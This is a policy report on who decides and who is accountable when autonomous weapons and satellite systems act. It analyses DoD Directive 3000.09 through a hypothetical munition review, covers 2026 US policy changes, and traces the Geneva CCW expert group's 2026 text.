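# Who Decides and What Executes: Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons and Space Systems

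## What it means to decide and what it means to execute

Weapons, rockets, satellites and communications networks now carry out many acts that people used to order one at a time. Software fires at an incoming shell, destroys a rocket that strays off course, steers a satellite away from debris or allocates scarce bandwidth, often faster than a person could read the warning. Human authority over such systems depends on who chose what the system would do, who could have stopped it, and who answers for a bad result. Deciding here means choosing the rule, target, priority or limit, with authority to choose otherwise and a duty to answer for the choice. Executing means carrying out a choice that someone has already made, which either a person or a program can do.

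Suppose a company sells satellite internet. In March, its engineers write an allocation rule, which tells software how to share out a scarce service. When demand on a satellite beam exceeds capacity, the software is to cut off areas on the cheapest tier until the rest fits. In November, an earthquake strikes and half the people in a province try to use their phones. Within forty milliseconds, with nobody at the company watching, the software cuts off one region, including a hospital that had bought the cheapest tier.

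By the definition above, the software only executed, because it had no authority to choose otherwise and cannot be held responsible. It is less obvious which person decided. The engineers chose the order in which areas lose service, but they never thought about earthquakes. A vice-president signed the release. The hospital's purchasing office picked the tier. The engineer on duty could have restored the link in ten minutes if anyone had phoned her. The case is made up, but *Decisions without deciders*, an essay in The Space Review on authority in military and commercial space systems, describes the pattern as ordinary. It says that bandwidth priorities, geofences and throttling rules look like engineering settings, but in a crisis they determine which military unit or hospital network stays connected.

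Armed forces have long drawn a similar line between command and control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control, in that doctrine, is a narrower authority over the carrying out of orders. (Most writing on autonomous weapons uses "control" more loosely, for the power to change what happens, and that is the sense from here on.)

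### Six points at which a person can decide

In 2018 a group of government experts met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the stages at which people interact with machines, from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to use and assessment afterwards. With some regrouping, the list also applies to a communications network.

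1. Writing the rule. Someone fixes what the system will respond to and how: a target profile for a weapon, an order of disconnection for a network. If a learned model does the allocating, the choice shifts to whoever picked its training data and its objective, and the company may be unable to establish later why the model cut one region and spared another.
2. Approving the design. Testers and lawyers judge whether the system does what its makers claim and whether anyone may lawfully use it. The design also settles whether a later override is physically possible. Delegations made this point in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018): hardware and software must let an operator exercise control while the system runs.
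3. Authorising deployment. A commander or an executive chooses the place, the period and the conditions. A weapon that is tolerable over open sea may be reckless beside a town.
4. Activating. Someone switches the system on. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) puts the difficulty, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where. At the satellite company, activation happened once, when the March rule went live, and nobody has thought about it since.
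5. Approving or vetoing a single act. A person says yes or no to this shot or this disconnection.
6. Reviewing afterwards. Someone reads the decision record, a log of what the system observed, which options it scored, which rule or model version it used and on whose authority. That person may then change the rule, discipline a colleague or order compensation.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) argue in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* that choices at one stage of military planning shape what is left to choose at the next, and that strategic, operational and tactical decisions influence one another long before anyone fires. Holland Michel (2024) argues in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that more points of human involvement may make it harder to work out who is responsible, because an early error can cascade and each later person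 can reasonably say they had no way to detect it. Six points of human involvement may therefore not give six chances to hold somebody to account. The satellite company fits this concern rather well, because its engineers can point to the vice-president, who can point to tests that nobody designed with hospitals in mind.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two stock phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop," dominate public debate. In the first arrangement, the system acts only after a person approves the particular act. In the second, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. Both phrases describe only how a person approves or vetoes a single act, not the decisions made beforehand. A missile with a human in the loop may still rely on a target profile that nobody checked, and people may have spent months making careful choices about a network that runs with nobody in or on the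 loop.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a finer scale from research on human-machine interaction, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reworked it into five levels, ordered from most to least human control. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program picks one target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program picks and attacks the target while a supervisor can abort. At the fifth, the program acts on goals set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement. A person is "in the loop" at both the second and third levels, but contributes more by choosing among several targets than by approving one.

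*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, but the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input. In this report, an autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it, whether or not a supervisor is watching.

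The metaphor's history explains some of the confusion. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to robotics, where a sensor and a motor form a real circuit that an engineer can extend through a person. The paper argues that systems that produce decisions mostly lack such a circuit, because information arrives from many places and the outcome does not flow back to each of them. That seems only half right for a satellite network, since its software measures the traffic after each change. But it is right about the hospital, which has no channel back into the system that cut it off.

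A veto is weaker when there is little chance to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may act too fast for a commander to intervene, or act where communications are down. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people tend to trust a machine's choice too much, especially when their only job is to override choices it has already made. An override is effective only if it can stop or reverse the act in time. The duty engineer's ten-minute restoration is soon enough for someone watching a film but not for a surgeon consulting a specialist over the link.

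### Control, responsibility, liability and contestability

When people ask whether a human was "in charge", they may be asking about control, responsibility, liability or contestability. Control is the ability to change the outcome, and responsibility is being open to blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay. A decision is contestable if an affected party can challenge it before someone who can change it or award a remedy.

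The duty engineer had some control, since she could have shortened the outage. But it is hard to blame her, because she received no alert that a hospital had lost service. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title as the work by Hepworth and colleagues, sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person decides freely, knows the circumstances, can act on that knowledge and can reasonably foresee the consequences. The engineer did not meet the knowledge condition. Suppose the rule's main author left the company in June and could change nothing by November. He is still to blame if he knew in March that hospitals were buying the cheapest tier and did not care.

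People can also be blamed for failures that were mostly not their fault. Holland Michel cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which some people blamed humans for responding badly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated. A company under pressure might blame its night shift in the same way.

Whether the hospital is compensated can depend on the contract rather than on who was at fault. A company that has promised a refund for every hour of outage, whatever the cause, must pay even when no employee did anything wrong, but if the contract excludes all claims for lost service, the hospital gets nothing even when an employee was plainly at fault.

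In all of these versions, the hospital might have no real chance to contest the cut-off. The complaints desk might only be able to repeat the rule. A court might hear the case, but if the company kept no decision record, The Space Review warns, nobody can verify that it honoured the priorities in its contracts or compensate whoever lost service. Conversely, a regulator could hear the hospital's complaint and order the company to put hospitals on a protected tier, but find nobody at fault and award no money.

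### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, imposes three basic duties on those who plan or carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change. The 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions contain all three duties.

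These duties fall on people and on states. The experts' 2018 report affirms that the law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It also repeats that states must determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand over to software because there is no fixed ratio for weighing civilian lives against military gain. Devitt notes that international case law holds the attacker to the standard of a "reasonable military commander". HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that decision-support software could reduce this judgment to a numerical computation, giving a commander an algorithmic justification for a conclusion that the law does not support.

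Commanders are criminally responsible for their own orders, and also for war crimes by subordinates if they knew, or had reason to know, of the crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a subordinate capable of committing a crime, which a missile is not. A prosecutor would have to examine what the people around the missile intended or knew, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think that in some cases none of them would have the intent or knowledge needed for criminal responsibility, such as when the commander, programmers and reviewers all failed to foresee a bizarre recognition error. They think that making the state pay for all civilian damage regardless of fault would not close that gap, because compensation repairs a loss but does not condemn a wrong as criminal law does.

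The three duties concern attacks, and a company that drops one region to keep its other customers online is not ordinarily attacking anyone. So the company cannot use them to decide whom to disconnect first, and the hospital has no claim under them. This gap is more awkward when service is cut off in wartime and the customers include armies.

### Is a rule written in advance already a decision?

One might object that it is a mistake to look for a person who decides at the last moment. A rule written in advance is also a human decision, and perhaps a better one than any veto, because the people who wrote it had months, test results and lawyers, while an officer in front of a screen has seconds. The Dutch government has defended a version of this position, called the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an operation. Ordinary military practice gives it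 some support. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, tells commanders in its manual on decision-making to establish the legal framework at the start of planning.

Devitt develops the idea by comparing it to an advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments doctors may give once the patient can no longer choose. A commander might likewise sign an "advance control directive" for a system that will act too fast, or too slowly, for human attention. Before signing, the commander would train with the system in simulation, with fast operations slowed down enough for a person to work through each choice. A commander who signed based on partial or misleading information would not be deciding freely, and so would not be fully responsible.

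The usual reply is that whoever writes a rule cannot foresee the circumstances in which software will apply it. Human Rights Watch (2018), which campaigns for human control over targeting, argues that nobody can program a machine in advance for every complex scenario it may face. Devitt acknowledges similar evidence from medicine, where many studies have found that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and the earlier conversations rarely covered what happened. She still thinks the approach might work for a limited set of functions, since engineers can restrict a machine in ways that nobody can restrict a disease.

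Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the Dutch position for fixed targets that planners have already located, but reject it where targets appear or move. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, long enough for the enemy to park a mobile radar next to a school. They contrast it with munitions that lock on to a target a person has already picked. The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case because in one mode it searches for targets inside a box that the operator has drawn. An earlier version that worked only in this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force sought a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

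These examples differ in how far the rule fixes the outcome. A definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, makes this more exact. A person controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur if they withheld the order. Whether someone has control then depends almost entirely on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the satellite company's engineers were thinking of Friday-evening streaming when they wrote their rule, they were not deciding what should happen in an earthquake, and it is hard to claim that they chose to disconnect a hospital. If they had listed disasters among the likely causes of overload and left hospitals on the cheapest tier anyway, they chose eight months in advance to disconnect hospitals in a disaster.

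## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Since November 2012, the US military has had a written policy on weapons that act on advance instructions. The current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal order to the armed services and the rest of the Department of Defense, so it does not bind the CIA or a police force, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

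The January 2023 reissue changed less than its length suggests. Breaking Defense (2023) counted 24 pages, up from 15 in the original. The additions included paragraphs of ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on what anyone may build. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found more clarification than change. In the Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core had not changed.

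### Who picks the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, had "a human operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" probably changes nothing.

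The directive calls an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised". Its design must let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the missile to its target.

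Under the glossary, a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who orders a strike on the column now crossing the bridge has therefore selected the target, while one who orders a strike on any tank of a given model in the valley has left the selection to the machine.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile could therefore fit the definition when a crew fires it at a lone convoy on a desert road, but fit poorly when the target is at a busy crossroads.

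### Judgment and approval

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This does not require a person to approve each shot, although readers often think it does. An autonomous weapon by definition fires without further intervention, and the directive sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, also points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

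The judgment can come earlier, for example when a commander chooses what the weapon will look for, where, for how long and under what conditions. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". War on the Rocks places human judgment at the point where someone authorises force before deploying the weapon. It uses this language instead of talking about loops because a loop suggests continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack, such as a shell that a gunner cannot call back after firing.

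This is close to the Dutch "wider loop" and has the same weakness in circumstances that nobody foresaw. To keep the weapon near the circumstances its commander had in mind, the directive requires it to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input. These limits do constrain the weapon, but a machine can check the time and its location more easily than it can detect that the building beside its target has become a field hospital.

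The directive does not define "appropriate". This vagueness lets officials require less human judgment for a ship's final defence against missiles, which must react within seconds, than for a munition searching for targets near a town, but it would also let them require little for both.

### An imagined munition goes through review

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, which circles like the Harpy NG until it finds something to hit. A commander draws a box on a map, sets a two-hour limit and launches the munition. It then attacks any vehicle in the box that carries a certain model of air-defence radar, without anyone approving the strike. Because the commander has named a type of target rather than a particular formation, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review under the directive.

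The Army addresses its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. If its staff are unsure whether the munition needs review, they can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the Pentagon's legal, testing, acquisition and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group only advises. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the munition before formal development begins.

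"Formal development" starts fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for others. So the Army could probably fly a demonstrator before any of the three had considered it.

At this stage most of the evidence consists of designs and plans. The Army has to show that:

- commanders will be able to exercise judgment, here through the box, the time limit and the target type;
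- the munition will stop hunting after two hours even if it has fuel for three;
- its targeting logic and the way units will use it account for risks to people and things that are not targets, such as a school bus parked next to the radar;
- the design limits the probability and consequences of failure, including tampering and cyber attack;
- the test plans are realistic and include an enemy who uses decoys or jamming;
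- the programme has a plan for following the department's AI principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second review comes before fielding, which means making the munition available for operational use, not just tests or exercises. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official as an approver, and the other two officials approve again. Soldiers must have demonstrated, with the actual screens, training and doctrine, that they can exercise judgment and use the munition lawfully. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The Army also needs a finished legal review and a working system for monitoring changes in the munition's surroundings, data and use. If the reviewers refuse approval, the flowchart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon.

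Approval covers the weapon as officials reviewed it. If the Army later trains the software to recognise missile launchers too, or wants to use the munition in cities, it must repeat both reviews, but only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive does not quantify "substantially", which leaves the Army a lot of discretion over software that its engineers might update every month.

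Smaller differences in design or purpose would exempt the munition from senior review. It would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if it had no hunting mode and could attack only a vehicle that a soldier had already selected. A supervised version that shot down drones attacking a staffed base or a crewed ship would be exempt as local defence against sudden or massed attack. A supervised version that defended uncrewed vehicles in the field would also be exempt. A version that jammed radars without destroying them could be exempt even without a supervisor, because the directive also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people, and a regional commander may not send the base-defence version hunting without fresh approval.

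In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement for senior review. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to announce it. The waiver applies only to senior review, so the Army would still have to test the munition, have lawyers assess it and design it for human judgment.

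If the munition hits the school bus, an investigator has several decisions to examine. Senior officials approved the design and the fielding, the Army certified the operators, and a commander chose the box. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it does not specify how to divide the blame among them. It also gives the families on the bus no compensation and no way to challenge the approval.

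Outsiders can hardly tell how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review since 2012. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems.

There is some recent evidence on one of the conditions, the department's AI principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects about six tenets based on those principles. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets,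 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Still, the fielding review requires a monitoring regime, and these answers suggest that some teams would not have one ready.

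### What the scope clause leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The 2023 text added the last of these exclusions and extended the one for unarmed platforms to those with a crew on board. The older clause, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, referred to "unarmed, unmanned platforms".

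The directive excludes cyberspace systems, so it would not require review of a program that spread through enemy networks and chose on its own which machines to disable. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department had seen no need to include those systems in the directive.

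The directive excludes a satellite that routes traffic for an army and a civilian telephone company, both because it is unarmed and because it is not a weapon system. A satellite that fired on something would be in scope, and the glossary counts space platforms among those that an operator can run remotely. If the communications satellite's software drops one battalion's link to keep another's, the directive does not require any official to have reviewed the rule it followed, and it makes no provision for a hospital that loses service in the same beam. The directive does list "communications degradation" among the causes of weapon failure, so the officials reviewing the loitering munition should ask what happens when its link goes dead, but they do not have to ask who at the satellite operator decided which links to drop first.

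A satellite that cues a weapon is harder to classify. Suppose it spots a mobile missile launcher and sends the coordinates to a battery on the ground. If an officer at the battery looks at the coordinates and selects the launcher, the battery is semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to point out potential targets to operators. If the coordinates go straight into the battery and it fires unaided, no person has selected the target, and the three officials must review the arrangement unless it qualifies as local defence.

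What they would be reviewing is less clear. The software that recognised the launcher may be on the satellite, while the battery only fires at the location the satellite sends. The battery is plainly a weapon system, but whether the satellite is part of it depends on a term that the directive leaves to the Defense Department's general dictionary. A sensible reviewer would examine the recognition software anyway, because the review covers target selection. After approval, though, the satellite's owners might update that software on their own schedule. The duty to monitor changes in a weapon's data inputs should catch some of these updates, if the people monitoring the battery learn of them.

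### The changes of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures US forces use to decide what to strike. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

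The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of force in their area. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply is about the present, so it does not necessarily contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future.

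The directive classifies a weapon as operator-supervised and autonomous if it initiates an attack while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon could already field such a weapon after senior review or under an exemption, so the doctrine creates no new permission. It tells planners to expect more of these systems, and it may also move target selection into planning software, which is harder to recognise as a weapon system.

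On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It followed a dispute over the limits that companies place on their products. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in February and March it took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

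The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. By that definition, software cannot hold a place in the chain. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

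The chain-of-command language does not settle how much a person must decide. A commander can act within the chain of command by approving each strike or by releasing a thousand munitions that hunt for targets with a single order. The memorandum criticises other countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but it never uses the phrase about human judgment and does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop it. The promise of accountability is also narrow. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", and the sentences just before concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but not mistaken strikes.

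The 90-day deadline, counted from 5 June, fell on 3 September. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no updated directive and no report on whether the department had met the deadline. An unpublished update may exist, given how the department handled the targeting doctrine, but the latest public text dates from January 2023.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team,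 called Project Agincourt, aims to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

The command may need authorisation from Congress before it can be established. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command requires a statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can establish it under existing law and notify Congress, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may require legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress was doubtful. If no legislation passes, Hegseth can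 delegate the powers he already has, according to the November planning memo.

Nothing announced so far gives the new command a role in senior review, and the munition would still need approval from the same officials. But those officials can expect more requests with tighter deadlines, because the Army already has orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review. The Senate bill would also let the command run its own operational tests. That would put testing partly under an organisation whose mission is to field the weapons quickly, and reviewers would seem to have little reason to find its results as persuasive as independent ones.

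### Too loose, too slow or badly defined

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It objected that the text does not define the appropriate level of judgment, that it replaces "shall" with "will" in places, and that outsiders cannot tell who decides when a weapon needs review. Campaigners at the UN talks on autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" instead, which they consider a stronger standard. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which examined the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive might make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Breaking Defense's sources partly agreed, but they welcomed the change because it turned a vague process into one that officials could complete.

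The complaint about secrecy is hard to answer. A reader can learn from the directive which offices must approve the loitering munition, but not whether they ever approved or refused one, or whether a deputy secretary waived the review. The complaint about "shall" and "will" seems minor by comparison.

Others think the military moves too cautiously. The June memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" in adopting AI to earlier administrations. In a September memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, and he set a ten-day target for legal reviews, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The memo covers approvals for counter-drone equipment and does not change Directive 3000.09.

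*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a fuller case for urgency. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote it, want US forces to experiment with autonomy in their own exercises now, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They write that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems there, but earlier in the paper they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia has only come closest. Russia's lead may therefore be too small to support their case for urgency.

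There is little evidence that the directive slows work on autonomous weapons. It exempts most supervised defences against missiles and drones, permits experiments before formal development and allows a waiver in an emergency. If almost no weapon had reached senior review by 2019, the review can hardly have delayed many. Programme managers may have avoided proposing autonomous weapons because they dreaded the process, but outsiders would find that hard to show.

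A third view is that the directive's structure is sound but its definitions need work. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Bondar and Mande also want a new definition, one that would cover any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". This would largely fix the problem of the cueing satellite, because the definition would cover the recognition software wherever it ran.

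It would also make a great deal of software subject to review, and CSIS does not explain how the reviewers would handle the extra work. Under the present rules, each program would need two rounds of approval by some of the busiest people in the Pentagon, and two more after every substantial change to its algorithms. The department could create a lighter review for software, but that would change the procedure as well as the definitions. No definition of an autonomous weapon would resolve Human Rights Watch's complaint, which is about how much human judgment is enough once everyone agrees that a weapon is autonomous.

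A satellite that only routes traffic would still fall outside the CSIS definition because it selects no targets. The paper also offers a looser reading, under which the directive would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That reading might cover a military satellite whose software cuts off a unit under attack, but it would not cover a commercial satellite that does the same.

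## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The US directive binds only one country's defence department. States that want common rules have mostly looked to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. As Anews explains, it works through protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the parties have agreed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

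The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed a list of guiding principles, including one from the group's 2018 report, that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The 2021 review conference did little more than reaffirm those principles, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Most governments there wanted to open treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more modest job of formulating "a set of elements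 of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document for three years.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, got his consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after stopping the clock on the 4th so that delegates could finish.

The text defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. In a statement for the record that evening, in den Bosch explained that "is capable of" applies to the whole definition, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon therefore counts if it can find and attack targets unaided, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, but not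 for a class of targets within which the machine chooses. The Pentagon's glossary makes nearly the same distinction, so the imagined radar-hunting munition would also be autonomous under the Geneva definition. Some delegates had worried that an exception for fire-and-forget missiles would make the definition too narrow, according to another United Nations transcript.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a draft from nine months earlier, described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That phrase seems to cover the satellite that cues a battery directly, a case the US directive leaves unclear. A satellite that only carries the battery's radio traffic fits the phrase less easily. Delegates were still suggesting alternatives to "functionally integrated" late in the talks.

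In den Bosch presented the adopted text to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the text requires "control and human judgment", a phrase Turkey quoted from it, so that attacks comply with the law. He said it also contains measures to reduce risk over the weapon's life and measures on responsibility. The December draft covers the same topics in the same order, in enough detail to show what these duties involve.

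Before an attack, states review whether the law would forbid the weapon, test it in realistic conditions and train the people who will use it. In December, the draft wording was that states "should" conduct legal reviews. According to Turkey, "should" had become "must" by the last evening. Turkey then put on record that each state would apply the requirement only as far as its own obligations went.

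The December draft has people limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements during an attack. The weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. A paragraph on those parameters was evidently still in the text on the last evening, when Turkey put on record that the paragraph did not preclude autonomous action within parameters a person had already authorised. The draft also asks for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. An army could therefore satisfy that clause with a munition that nobody can call back, provided it destroys itself after a set time, such as two hours.

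After an attack, states must investigate incidents that may involve violations and ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command.

### What disappeared from the drafts

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts of 18 December 2025 and of 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The words "predictable" and "reliable" were removed and restored during the drafting. An early version called on states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". That sentence had been removed by December, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The July draft again required all four qualities, this time of the weapon's "operation and functioning", and the ICRC (2026) welcomed the change. On 3 September,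 in den Bosch told delegates that some of them did not accept certain terms as agreed language in the law of war, but that many others cared a great deal about the paragraph. He seems to have meant these four words. He kept the paragraph and added a clarification, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted text contains none of the four words.

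In den Bosch openly made at least one large cut himself. He removed a paragraph from the December draft that told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal but could accept it.

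The later cuts are more contentious. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on changes that removed the four words, the references to design and development, and the mention of ethical considerations. The changes also narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war. Three people familiar with the talks told the Washington Post, as relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti, that American and Russian delegations, with about ten lawyers, worked for some 15 hours in closed session. The Post also reported the deletion of a provision, not listed by Human Rights Watch, that required a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike.

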